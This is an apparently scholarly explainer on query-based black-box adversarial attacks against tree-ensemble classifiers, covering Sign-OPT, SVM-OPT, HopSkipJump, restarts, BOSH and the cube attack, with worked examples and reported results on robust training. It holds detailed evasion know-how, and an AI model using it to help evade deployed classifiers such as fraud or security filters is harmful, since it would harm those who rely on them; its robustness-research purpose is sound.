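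On trees, an adversarial answer proves that the label changes at or before the current distance, but an unchanged label doesn't prove that the first change is farther away, because the ray may have entered an adversarial box and left it again. The ensemble from the previous section has a small adversarial box (3 < x1 ≤ 4 and 2 < x2 ≤ 3) and a second adversarial region at x1 above 10. A ray with slope 0.49 misses the box, so g is 11.14. A ray with slope 0.51 passes through the box, so g is only 4.40, but at a distance of 11.14 it has reached x1 = 9.92, between the two regions. The attacker gets the label "negative" there and rejects a much better direction. OPT's local search would make the same mistake, since it also starts at the old distance.

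Signs do have an advantage over measured distances near such jumps, because a single probe that lands on the far side of a jump can dominate the average in OPT. In Sign-OPT, that probe uses one query and has no more weight than any other.

### The Sign-OPT loop

With Q random vectors, the attacker estimates the gradient of g as

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q.

Each u_q therefore enters the average as it is if it makes the distance longer, and reversed if it makes the distance shorter. The full attack runs as follows:

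1. Measure g along 100 random directions and start from the best. To force a particular class, use 100 training examples of that class to set the directions instead.
2. Draw Q random vectors and find the sign for each with one query.
3. Compute ĝ and replace θ by θ − ηĝ, choosing the step size η by the same line search as in OPT.
4. Measure g along the new θ by binary search and return to step 2.

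The two probes above use θ = (1, 1), ε = 0.1 and the vectors (0, −1) and (0, 1). Their signs are −1 and +1, so ĝ = (0, 1) and the new direction is (1, 1 − η). With η = 1/3, the direction has slope 2/3 and points exactly at the corner (3, 2). A step of η = 0.4 goes slightly too far, but g still falls from 4.24 to 3.89.

*Sign-OPT* uses Q = 200 throughout. In its tests, changing Q did not affect the final perturbation size, but a small Q made the estimates noisier and slowed the attack's convergence.

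### What the signs measure on a flat wall

On a single flat wall it is possible to work out exactly what the attacker learns. Put the original input at zero, and suppose the ray enters the adversarial region through the wall x_j = t, with t positive. Then g(θ) = t‖θ‖/θ_j. The test point is adversarial if its value for feature j is above t, which happens when

(θ_j + εu_j)/‖θ + εu‖ > θ_j/‖θ‖.

The label thus shows whether feature j accounts for a larger share of the new direction's length than of θ's. If θ has length 1 and ε is small, the condition simplifies to u_j > θ_j(θ·u). With 784 features, a typical θ_j has magnitude of about 1/28, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the label depends almost entirely on whether u_j is positive.

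When the attacker averages 200 such vectors, entry j of ĝ is near −0.80, because the average absolute value of a normally distributed entry is 0.80. Every other entry is near zero, with a typical error of 0.07. Entry j is much larger in magnitude than the others, but the 783 small errors together form a vector of length 2, so ĝ still lies about 68 degrees from the true gradient.

Even so, a step with η = 0.1 raises θ_j from 0.036 to about 0.116, which reduces the distance from 28t to about 9t, provided the ray still enters through the same wall.

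Sign-OPT uses all 200 queries to identify one feature, j. An attacker who assumed that the target was a tree ensemble could in principle identify it with about ten. Starting just past the wall, the attacker would move half of the features slightly back towards the original and check whether the old label returned. That shows which half contains feature j, and ten halvings are enough for 784 features. This works only if the small moves can't cross another wall. Sign-OPT doesn't use this shortcut because the method makes no assumption about the kind of model, and in a neural network nearly every feature affects the slope.

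### SVM-OPT

The signs can also be combined in another way. If z is the true gradient, then z·u_q should be positive for every vector with sign +1 and negative for every vector with sign −1. SVM-OPT, a variant in the same paper, looks for the shortest vector z that separates the two groups with a fixed margin:

minimize ‖z‖² subject to y_q(z·u_q) ≥ 1 for every q,

where y_q is the sign found for u_q. This is the standard problem behind a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. (The paper prints the constraint as z·u_q ≥ y_q, which would not force z·u_q to be negative when the sign is −1, so this is presumably a slip.)

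SVM-OPT takes the same number of queries but more computation. *Sign-OPT* found the two variants "remarkably similar" on every dataset, probably because their estimates point in almost the same direction. If the random vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, the shortest z that meets the constraints points in exactly the same direction as the sum of the signed vectors. Two hundred random vectors in 784 dimensions are close to perpendicular, so the two estimates can't differ much.

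When there are fewer features than vectors, the estimates can differ, and on trees the SVM problem may have no solution. For example, at a corner such as (3, 2), u and −u can both increase the distance, and no z has a positive inner product with both.

### The convergence bound

The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT rests on three assumptions. The gradient of g must change at a bounded rate, its length must never exceed some constant, and the errors in the gradient estimates must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. After T iterations with d features, the expected length of the gradient is then of the order of

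√d/√T + d/√Q.

The last line of the published proof has d/T as the first term, but the step size given in the theorem leads to √d/√T.

The second term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. To keep it constant as the number of features grows, Q would have to grow with the square of that number, so going from 28 features to 784 would take 784 times as many signs per iteration. In the experiments, however, Q made no difference to the final result.

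Tree ensembles violate the theorem's assumptions because g has kinks and its gradient is unbounded. On a single wall, the gradient has length t√(1 − θ_j²)/θ_j² for a θ of length 1, which grows without limit as θ_j approaches zero. For a typical starting direction with 784 features, it is about 784t. As with OPT, the theorem therefore does not guarantee anything about the perturbation size on trees.

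### What 200 queries buy

In each iteration, OPT uses about 180 queries to measure 20 distances, while Sign-OPT uses 200 queries to get 200 signs. The line search and the new measurement of g add a similar number of queries to both methods. A Sign-OPT iteration therefore takes about as many queries as an OPT iteration but uses ten times as many random vectors.

Each sign carries less information than a measured distance. Ma and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a version of Sign-OPT that uses perpendicular random vectors. If g is smooth, the average cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is close to √(2q/(πd)) for q signs and d features. For 200 signs and 784 features, the cosine is 0.40, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, compared with 81 degrees for OPT's estimate from 20 distances.

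Ma and colleagues also note that, under certain assumptions, the speed of descent depends on the square of this cosine. The square is about 0.16 for Sign-OPT and 0.026 for OPT, so an attacker using Sign-OPT should progress roughly six times as fast as one using OPT for the same number of queries.

That estimate agrees well with the saving that *Sign-OPT* reports, which is five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks. All of its target models were neural networks: one convolutional network each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The average L2 distances were:

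| Dataset | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 4.24 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 3.12 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

On ImageNet, Sign-OPT found adversarial examples closer to the original images with 30,000 queries than OPT did with 160,000. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT with 4,000 queries beat OPT with three times as many.

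These experiments do not show that the saving carries over to trees. The calculation gives some reason to expect it, because g is smooth wherever neighbouring rays enter through the same wall. For data with few features, though, the attacker needs fewer than 200 signs. With 28 features, an estimate from 20 signs is about 56 degrees from the gradient. Using 20 measured distances instead reduces the angle to about 50 degrees but takes nine times as many queries. With only 20 signs, the line search takes more queries than estimating the direction.

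### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) builds on Boundary Attack instead of OPT. Like Boundary Attack, it keeps an adversarial point and moves it closer to the original, but it uses failed probes as well as successful ones to choose the direction. Each iteration has three stages.

First, the attacker does a binary search on the line between the current adversarial point and the original, and stops just on the adversarial side of the boundary. Under L2, the search narrows the line to d^(−3/2) of its length, where d is the number of features. This takes 15 queries when d is 784 and eight when d is 28.

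Next, the attacker estimates which way the adversarial region lies. From the boundary point x_t, the attacker draws B random vectors u_b of length 1 and queries x_t + δu_b for each. The answer φ_b is +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. The estimate is

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b,

where φ̄ is the average of all the answers. The attacker then scales v to length 1. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random samples.

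Subtracting φ̄ corrects for an imbalance between the two labels. The boundary point lies slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the probes may be adversarial. If 70 out of 100 are, φ̄ is 0.4, and each adversarial probe gets a weight of 0.6 while each of the others gets −1.4. Probes with the rarer label, which carry more information, therefore get more weight. If all the probes have the same label, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

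Finally, the attacker moves from x_t along v by the current distance divided by √t, where t is the iteration number. If the new point isn't adversarial, the attacker halves the step until it is. The next iteration begins with a binary search from this point back towards the original.

Halving the step matters on trees because an adversarial box has a far side that a long step can overshoot. Suppose the attacker is at the left wall of the small box, at about (3, 2.5), and v points along the x1 axis. The first step has length 3.91 and goes through the box to x1 = 6.91. Half that step still overshoots, landing at 4.95, but a quarter of it lands at 3.98, just inside the right wall. The search back towards the original then reduces the distance to it from 3.91 to 3.76.

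The rule only requires the step to stay adversarial, so the distance to the original input can rise. In the original two-tree ensemble, an attacker at (3, 3) in the first iteration moves 4.24 to the right, to (7.24, 3). The line from there back to the original input crosses the boundary at (4.83, 2), where the distance is 5.23, up from 4.24. Steps shrink in later iterations, so the same move in the ninth is only 1.41 long and brings the distance down to 3.63, almost the minimum of 3.61.

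The size of the probes, δ, is the distance from the original divided by the number of features. Chen and colleagues chose it to balance the error from the boundary's curvature, which grows with probe size, against the error from the inexact binary search, which grows as the probes shrink. With 784 features and a distance of 1, a probe changes a typical feature by about 0.00005. That is enough to cross the boundary when the point is right next to it. But a service that rounds pixels to 256 levels would turn nearly all of these probes into the same input, so the attacker would need larger ones.

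The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with √t, so that later estimates are more accurate. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) give a range of 100 to 632 queries per iteration, compared with 200 for Sign-OPT. The attack reaches 632 at the fortieth iteration, when it has used about 17,000 probes in total, compared with about 840 after the first five iterations. They ran both attacks on XGBoost models but did not test OPT, so their results don't show whether Sign-OPT's query saving over OPT holds on trees either.

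### How the two estimates differ

Sign-OPT places all its probes at the same distance from the original input and uses their labels to estimate how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. HopSkipJump instead samples around a point on the boundary, both nearer to the original and farther from it, and estimates from the labels which direction is perpendicular to the boundary at that point.

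On a flat part of the decision boundary, x_j = t, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT differ little, since both turn the search ray towards the axis of feature j. HopSkipJump's estimate points on average along that axis. If the ray's direction θ has length 1, Sign-OPT's descent direction is on average a multiple of e_j − θ_jθ, where e_j is the vector with 1 in entry j and 0 elsewhere. The vectors e_j and e_j − θ_jθ differ only by a multiple of θ, and adding a multiple of θ to θ doesn't turn the ray.

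Experimental results are consistent with this. *Sign-OPT* found the two attacks comparable on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with HopSkipJump slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes better in the end. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern on a vision transformer. After 1,000 queries, the average L2 distance was 37.8 for HopSkipJump and 51.1 for Sign-OPT, but after 10,000 it was 5.6 for HopSkipJump and 4.6 for Sign-OPT.

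*Sign-OPT* attributes HopSkipJump's worse final results to a noisier estimate, based on one point instead of two. That is doubtful, since both attacks multiply each random vector by a single label and compare it with a boundary they have already located. HopSkipJump's early lead is easier to explain. It starts with batches of 100 probes, while Sign-OPT uses 200 and must first compare 100 starting directions.

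The difference is larger under L-infinity, where HopSkipJump replaces each entry of the estimate with its sign and so moves every feature by the same amount. Near a single threshold on feature j, only the entry for that feature has a meaningful sign. The other signs are noise, so the attacker moves those features up or down at random by the full step. These moves may not increase the L-infinity distance, but they can cross other thresholds and undo the progress.

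HopSkipJump's theory also assumes a smooth model. Chen and colleagues proved that the attack converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, assuming the attacker knows the exact gradient of the score and that gradient is never zero on the boundary. The proof covers step sizes that shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t used in the actual attack. A second theorem, also for a smooth score, shows that the estimate points in the right direction on average as δ approaches zero. On a single flat wall, symmetry gives the same result without smoothness, so for trees the theory leaves open the behaviour where walls meet.

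### Label-only attacks on forests and other trees

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on a random forest. They set each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was above a cutoff, and trained the forest on the result. The attacker submitted ordinary grey-scale images and saw only the label. With a cutoff of 0.1, the forest was 96% accurate, and HopSkipJump brought about 96% of the adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 in 1,000 queries. With a cutoff of 0.5, the forest was 94.5% accurate, and HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, while Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000.

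The result for the lower cutoff is less impressive than it looks. A black pixel becomes a 1 once its value exceeds 0.1, and raising all 784 pixels by that amount takes an L2 distance of only 2.8. An attacker could therefore erase the digit by making every pixel the forest receives a 1, and still stay within the limit.

The higher cutoff is a better test. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and flipping one of these takes a change of at least 0.4, so a Euclidean distance of 3 allows at most 56 such flips. To reach that distance, the attack has to find a fairly small set of pixels that matter, and the direction estimate clearly helped at this cutoff. The forest is still unusual because it has a single effective threshold per feature.

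Later work has mostly reused these attacks on trees or replaced the direction estimate. In one comparison on a random forest in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, HopSkipJump was less effective than a random search that also used the model's scores.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the direction estimate with a ranking of features by SHAP, a method that credits each feature with a share of the prediction. The attacker makes random changes, mainly to the highest-ranked features, until the label changes, and then finds the boundary by binary search. Next, the attacker moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move that leaves the input adversarial. This last stage suits trees because it removes changes that cross no useful threshold, and it needs at most K·d queries for K moves on each of d features.

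The attack succeeded within ten iterations for 95.7% to 100% of inputs across five datasets, against XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting library), random forests and single decision trees. These figures are hard to compare with those for Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump because Kazoom and colleagues count iterations instead of queries and report no perturbation sizes in their results table. They also don't count the work of obtaining the SHAP values, which an attacker who sees only labels would have to estimate with further queries.

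## Corners, local minima and restarts

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump improve an adversarial example through small changes. They stop making progress at a local minimum, a point where every small change either restores the original label or increases the distance to the original input. Local minima are common on trees because the adversarial region consists of boxes. If a box has no adversarial neighbours, its closest point to the original input is a local minimum, even if a much closer box exists elsewhere.

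### A trap with three trees

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three trees and two features, each ranging from 0 to 25:

- Tree 1: if x1 ≤ 3, it gives −20 for x2 ≤ 2 and 5 otherwise. If x1 > 3, it gives 5 for x2 ≤ 5 and −5 otherwise.
- Tree 2: if x2 ≤ 10, it gives −1 for x1 ≤ 15 and 10 otherwise. If x2 > 10, it gives 1 for x1 ≤ 5 and 3 otherwise.
- Tree 3: if x2 ≤ 20, it gives 3 for x1 ≤ 10 and 10 otherwise. If x2 > 20, it gives 1 for x1 ≤ 20 and 10 otherwise.

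The label is the sign of the total. Adding up the three outputs gives this map:

| | x1 ≤ 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 10 to 15 | 15 to 20 | x1 > 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 > 20 | 7 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| 10 to 20 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 to 10 | 7 | −3 | −3 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 to 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| x2 ≤ 2 | −18 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 25 |

The original input is (23, 23), in the top right cell, and its label is positive. The nearest adversarial example is (20, 23), 3 away. Lowering x1 to 20 changes tree 3's output from 10 to 1, which makes the total negative.

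The attacker starts far from the original input, at (3, 2), in a small adversarial box that touches no other. A binary search towards the original input happens to take the attacker out of this box. The midpoint (13, 12.5) is positive, the next one, (8, 7.25), is negative, and the search ends at about (10, 9.35), on the wall of a different box. Small improvements then move the attacker up that wall to the corner (10, 10), where they end because raising x1 any further makes the total 4 and raising x2 makes it 1.

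From this corner, the adversarial region does continue to the best point, but the route first leads away from the original input:

| Point | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 26 | 18.4 |
| (5, 10) | 31 | 22.2 |
| (5, 20) | 21 | 18.2 |
| (5, 23) | 18 | 18.0 |
| (20, 23) | 3 | 3.0 |

An attack that accepts only improvements never makes the first move, so it stops at an L2 distance six times the minimum. Zhang and colleagues propose an attack that reads the trees and can go straight from (10, 10) to (5, 20), because each step changes the leaf that the input reaches in one tree, however far the input has to move.

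Sign-OPT also gets stuck here, because it tests new directions only at the old distance of 18.4. At that distance from the original, a ray slightly flatter than the diagonal reaches about (9.3, 10.7), and a slightly steeper one reaches about (10.6, 9.4). Both points are positive, so the attacker concludes that both directions are worse. But the flatter ray, with a slope of 0.9, passes through the top row of adversarial cells near (20, 20.3), at a distance of 4.04.

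HopSkipJump centers its probes on the corner. If the probes are small, about a quarter land inside the box and are adversarial. The estimated direction then points into the box along the diagonal, directly away from the original input, so the binary search back toward that input ends at the same corner.

### An idealized calculation

An attacker could check every direction around a corner when there are two features, but this becomes impractical with many. In an idealized case, suppose that k features sit exactly at thresholds, and that moving any one of them back across its threshold restores the original label. The other features can move a little without changing any tree's output. A random probe moves each feature up or down independently with equal probability. It stays adversarial only if all k features stay on the right side of their thresholds, which happens with probability 2^(−k).

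At k = 10 the probability is 1 in 1,024, so 200 probes yield about 0.2 useful answers on average, and there is an 82% chance that they yield none.

The direction estimate deteriorates even before useful answers run out. When the ray enters through a single wall, the entry for the relevant feature in Sign-OPT's estimate averages 0.80 in magnitude, compared with a random error of about 0.07. Under the assumptions above, each additional threshold halves that average:

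| Features at thresholds | Useful answers in 200 probes | Average size of a relevant entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

When five features are at thresholds, each relevant entry is already smaller than the random error. With ten, the attacker would need about 400,000 probes to make the two equal.

The calculation is too optimistic for Sign-OPT, whose probes all lie at the same distance from the original input. A probe can therefore push the k features further only by reducing the changes in others. If the k features are the only ones that have changed, no probe can succeed. At the corner (10, 10), for example, one probe in four should give a useful answer by the formula, but none of Sign-OPT's probes does.

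The calculation is too pessimistic in another respect. A real ensemble may have some margin to spare, so the input stays adversarial after one feature crosses back. The attack also typically begins with one feature at a threshold, rather than ten, and meets more thresholds as it gets closer to the original input, so progress slows gradually.

Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many thresholds can matter. While running their attack on boosted trees, they counted the trees that had a box edge at the current point. The average was 6.1 of 20 trees on a diabetes dataset with eight features, 13.5 of 300 on HIGGS and 124.7 of 400 on MNIST. These counts overstate k because several trees may share a threshold, crossing an edge may leave the label unchanged, and the attack always moves to the nearest point of a cell, which tends to be a corner. But even if k were half the HIGGS count, only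 about two in 200 answers would be useful to an attacker.

### When every probe gives the same answer

If all 200 probes in Sign-OPT keep the original label, every sign is +1 and the formula returns the plain average of the random vectors, which points in a random direction. With 784 features, this average has a length of about 2 rather than near zero, so the attacker can't detect the failure from the length alone. The line search then uses more queries on steps along this direction, each with about the same poor chance of success as a probe. The attacker can avoid this by checking whether all the signs agree and stopping before the line search if they do.

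In HopSkipJump, identical answers cancel out and leave no direction at all, so an implementation needs a separate rule for what to do next.

The two estimates also differ when exactly one of 200 probes succeeds. HopSkipJump gives the successful probe a weight of 1.99 and each of the others −0.01. If the random vectors are nearly perpendicular, as they are with 784 features, the estimate lies within about 4 degrees of the successful probe. Sign-OPT gives all 200 vectors equal weight, so its step is about 86 degrees from the successful probe. Subtracting the average sign would largely remove this weakness from Sign-OPT without extra queries.

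### Local minima on trained models

The three-tree example is artificial, but Zhang and colleagues also found local minima on trained models. They tested a search that moves the input across one cell wall at a time, changing a single feature, and stops when no such move gives a closer adversarial example. On the MNIST model, its average L2 perturbation was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for a search that could change several features at once to reach a different leaf. On HIGGS, which has far fewer features, the averages were much closer, at 0.011 and 0.009. Both searches had access to every threshold, so the restriction to single-feature moves caused the larger perturbations.

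Even the better search often stopped short of the optimum. Zhang and colleagues compared its final points with exact solutions and counted the trees in which the two reached different leaves. The median was 23 of 300 trees on HIGGS and 33 of 400 on MNIST. They then looked for a sequence of moves from the final point to the optimum in which every move reduced the distance and kept the input adversarial. In the median case on HIGGS, the best sequence they found included a move that changed eight trees at once, which an attacker who sees only labels has to find by chance.

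On HIGGS, the attack's starting points, found by binary search from random adversarial points, differed from the optimum by a median of 62 trees. Hard-label attacks usually begin from similar points.

A stuck search can sometimes escape by making larger random jumps. In their full attack, Zhang and colleagues do this by changing each feature with probability 0.1 to a nearby random value. They try this up to 300 times and continue the search if a trial gives a closer adversarial example. A hard-label attacker could do the same using one query per trial, since checking the label and the distance requires no access to the trees. The jumps are most likely to help when a better box is nearby and can be reached by changing only a few features.

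### Starting again from elsewhere

The alternative is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the closest adversarial example. This works very well in the three-tree example, where any ray from (23, 23) that reaches x1 = 20 while x2 is above 20 and at most 25 enters the best part of the adversarial region. These rays span about 79 of the 360 degrees, so ten random directions have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, if the coarse search uses small enough steps. With its usual 100 random directions, Sign-OPT would almost certainly avoid getting stuck. It gets stuck in the example because it starts at (3, 2).

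Chen and colleagues, who tested HopSkipJump on neural networks, warned that a targeted attack, which begins at an arbitrary image of the chosen class, may end in a bad local minimum. They left better starting points to future work.

With more features, the best region may occupy a far smaller share of the possible directions. If each start has a 5% chance of leading to it, 20 starts find it 64% of the time and 40 starts find it 87% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, those rates fall to 2% and 4%. In both cases, doubling the number of starts doubles the number of queries.

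BOSH tries to get the benefit of many starts for fewer queries. It leaves the local search to an existing hard-label attack and decides which searches deserve more queries. Instead of following one path from start to finish, the attacker keeps a pool of paths and combines two techniques:

- Successive halving runs all the paths for a short time, drops the weaker ones and spends the following queries on the rest.
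- Bayesian optimization chooses new starting points. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to predict which untested points are likely to lead to small perturbations.

Suppose a full run takes 16,000 queries and the attacker has 16 starting points. Running all of them to the end takes 256,000 queries. With successive halving, the attacker might give each path 1,000 queries, then continue the best eight to a total of 2,000 each, the best four to 4,000, the best two to 8,000 and the last one to 16,000. This takes 48,000 queries, three times as many as a single run but less than a fifth as many as 16 full runs.

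The attacker may drop a path that would have ended up best. Suppose one path in the three-tree example has reached (10, 10), at an L2 distance of 18.4, while another is at (5, 12), at 21.1. The first is closer but stuck. The second can follow the edge of the adversarial region up to x2 = 20, then right and finally up to (20, 23), getting closer all the way. An attacker who keeps only the closer path at this stage loses the one that leads to the minimum. Longer trial periods reduce this risk but also reduce the saving.

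Bayesian optimization has a related problem on trees. Its predictions are useful when similar starting points give similar results, but a small change in direction can make a ray miss an adversarial box. The method can still work if good starting points cluster in part of the input space, as they do in the three-tree example.

BOSH found smaller perturbations than OPT on boosted trees, and overall it needed about a tenth as many queries as repeated random starts would. *BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2021) later applied Bayesian optimization to another label-only attack, but against neural networks.

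Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh tested plain restarts on tree models. They ran Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and two other attacks from 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 40 starting points and kept the smallest perturbation for each input. They attacked an ordinary and a robustly trained XGBoost model for each of four datasets and averaged the results over 50 test inputs. More starting points could produce smaller perturbations, but the computation grew in proportion to their number. Their own attack, which reads the model's trees, found small perturbations from only a few starts and could be orders of magnitude faster than the others.

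They measured running time, but for a black-box attacker the number of queries grows in the same way. Forty starts of HopSkipJump, for example, would use about 680,000 queries at forty iterations each. In their paper's main comparison, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had one starting point per input and the tree-reading attack had 20, so part of the difference in perturbation size may come from the extra starts.

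## Random and evolutionary search on scores

An attacker who sees scores can make a large change to the input, check whether the margin has fallen, and undo the change if it hasn't. This search needs no gradient and, unlike Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, no adversarial example to start from. It suits trees because a large change is likely to cross thresholds, while a small one usually leaves the input in the same cell.

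Andriushchenko and Hein describe a very simple version, the cube attack, in an appendix to *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Their paper is mainly about training robust trees, and they wanted an attack fast enough to run during training.

### The cube attack

The attacker fixes a budget ε and tries to solve

min y·F(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where F is the ensemble's total and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The product y·F is the margin, and the label changes when it falls below zero. The permitted inputs fill a box of half-width ε around the original, which is where the attack gets its name. The search runs as follows:

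1. Start at the original input and record its margin.
2. For each feature independently, draw a change of −2ε with probability p/2, +2ε with probability p/2, or zero with probability 1 − p. The default for p is 0.5.
3. Add these changes to the current point and clip each feature to within ε of its original value. For images, also clip it to the permitted pixel range.
4. Query the result. Keep it if its margin is strictly lower than the current one, and otherwise keep the old point.
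5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of proposals.

A change of 2ε is the full width of the box, so a feature at one end of its range can reach the other in a single step. After clipping, every feature that moves is at one end or the other. About half the features move in the first proposal. In later proposals, a feature already at one end moves only if the sampled change is toward the other end, so the share falls to about a quarter. With 784 features, about 392 move at first and about 196 later, or fewer if many pixels are already at their limits.

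The procedure is a form of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one current solution, makes one altered copy and continues with the better of the two.

The result lies at a corner of the box, except that a feature keeps its original value if it drew zero in every accepted proposal. The attacker therefore tests at most three values of each feature, the original and the two ends. The paper's claim that the result always lies at a corner is nearly right but omits this exception.

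### The two-tree ensemble again

In the two-tree ensemble with a half-width of 3.5, each feature can be −3.5, 0 or 3.5. If the first proposal from (0, 0) is (3.5, 0), the total rises from −3 to −1 and the attacker keeps the new point. The attack then succeeds when a proposal raises x2 to 3.5 and leaves x1 at 3.5, because the total becomes +1.

With a half-width of 2.5, success is impossible because x1 cannot pass 3. The attacker can still reduce the margin to 1 by raising x2 to 2.5, but no proposal can reduce it further. The attacker cannot tell from the scores alone whether success is impossible or the proposals have just been unlucky.

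A hard-label attacker sees no change in the label at (3.5, 0) and, under the cube attack's acceptance rule, would return to the original input. The attack would then succeed only if a single proposal crossed both thresholds, which has a probability of 1/16. If the attacker instead kept every failed proposal, the point would move randomly around the box, and a feature that had crossed its threshold would stay across it three times out of four.

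The average number of queries is easy to calculate for this ensemble, and also for a larger one with ten such trees on ten different features, all of which must change their output:

| Feedback and rule | Two thresholds | Ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, return to the original after each failure | 16 | about 1,000,000 |
| Labels, keep each failed proposal | 8 | about 1,100 |
| Scores, keep improvements only | 7 | about 75 |

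In real ensembles, crossing a threshold can also raise the margin, and more than one set of crossings may change the label. Still, a score is clearly more useful when the attacker has to cross more thresholds.

The last crossing takes 53 of the 75 queries on average. With nine thresholds crossed, a proposal succeeds only if the tenth feature moves up and none of the other nine moves back, which has a probability of 1/4 × (3/4)⁹, or about 1.9%. Reducing p to 0.2 at that point would halve the 53 queries, but the cube attack keeps p fixed.

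### From a fixed box to a distance

The cube attack takes ε as given, so an attacker who wants the minimal perturbation has to run it at several values of ε, for example by bisection. In the two-tree ensemble, if the attack succeeds at ε = 3.5 and fails at 2.5, the next run is at 3. That run fails because x1 has to exceed 3, so the next is at 3.25. Ten runs narrow the interval from a width of 1 to about 0.001.

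A run can fail even when the box contains an adversarial corner. With ten proposals per run, the attacker misses such a corner 19% of the time, and the bisection then searches only larger boxes. With 50 proposals, the chance of a miss here is below one in 20,000, but it would be much higher with more thresholds to cross.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack from 20 starting points, with 100 queries per iteration. They found that it generally worked well but was unreliable on some datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, its average L-infinity distance was more than twice the minimum.

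### How much the attack misses

Andriushchenko and Hein measured the attack by robust test error, the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies either as they are or after some change within ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this error because it may miss adversarial examples.

They also calculated an upper bound by adding up the worst leaf value that any input in the box can reach in each tree. If the sum still gives the correct label, no input in the box can change it. In the two-tree ensemble with a half-width of 2.5, tree A can only return −1 and tree B can at worst return +1. With the constant −1, the total is −1, which proves the label is safe. If the sum gives the wrong label, the input may still be safe, because there may be no single input that reaches the worst leaf in every tree.

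For the exact error, they used the mixed-integer method of Kantchelian and colleagues, changed to ask only whether an adversarial example exists within ε. Even then, it took up to 5.5 days for one model. The results for boosted trees of depth 4 on five of the eight two-class datasets, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary trees: cube attack | Ordinary trees: exact | Robust trees: cube attack | Robust trees: exact | Robust trees: upper bound |
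|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 81.0 | 81.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 51.3 | 55.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 59.1 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 84.0 | 99.8 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Speed-limit and roadworks signs | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

On the robustly trained models, the attack matched the exact error on seven of the eight datasets and fell 0.3 points short on the other. The slow solver is unnecessary when the attack and the upper bound give the same error.

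The attack did much worse on some ordinary models, the kind an outside attacker is more likely to face. For the digits 1 and 5, about a third of the vulnerable inputs appeared safe.

The researchers also gave the attack an advantage over an outsider, who can query only the finished model. They ran 20 proposals after each round of boosting, starting each time from the perturbation found in the previous round. For the robust digit model, which has 126 trees, that comes to about 2,500 proposals per input.

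### Training against the attack

Kantchelian and colleagues introduced adversarial boosting, which adds adversarial examples to the training data in each boosting round. Andriushchenko and Hein tried this with the cube attack, using ten proposals per round and equal numbers of clean and altered inputs. On trees of depth 4, it reduced the exact robust test error for the digits 1 and 5 from 90.7% to 9.0%, while ordinary test error rose from 0.1% to 1.3%. On the traffic signs, it raised the robust error from 6.0% to 8.4%. Their training method, which minimizes an upper bound on the loss, gave a lower exact robust error on all eight datasets.

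The cube attack can also underestimate the error of models trained against it. For one such model, with trees of depth 8 on the same traffic signs, it found an error of 6.1%, while the exact figure was 13.3%. For the ordinary model of that depth, it found 19.6%, close to the exact 19.7%. Perhaps training on inputs near the corners of the box protected the model there but not elsewhere.

### When corners are enough

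Andriushchenko and Hein defend the restriction to corners by arguing that the boxes are small, so an adversarial region is unlikely to pass through the interior and miss every corner.

For trees, checking all the corners of the box would be an exact test if each feature has at most one threshold in its permitted range. That threshold splits the range into two parts, each containing an end, so every cell that extends into the box contains a corner. A second threshold on the same feature creates a middle part that contains neither end, so checking only the corners can miss cells. Three thresholds on each of three features divide the box into up to 64 cells, only eight of which contain a corner.

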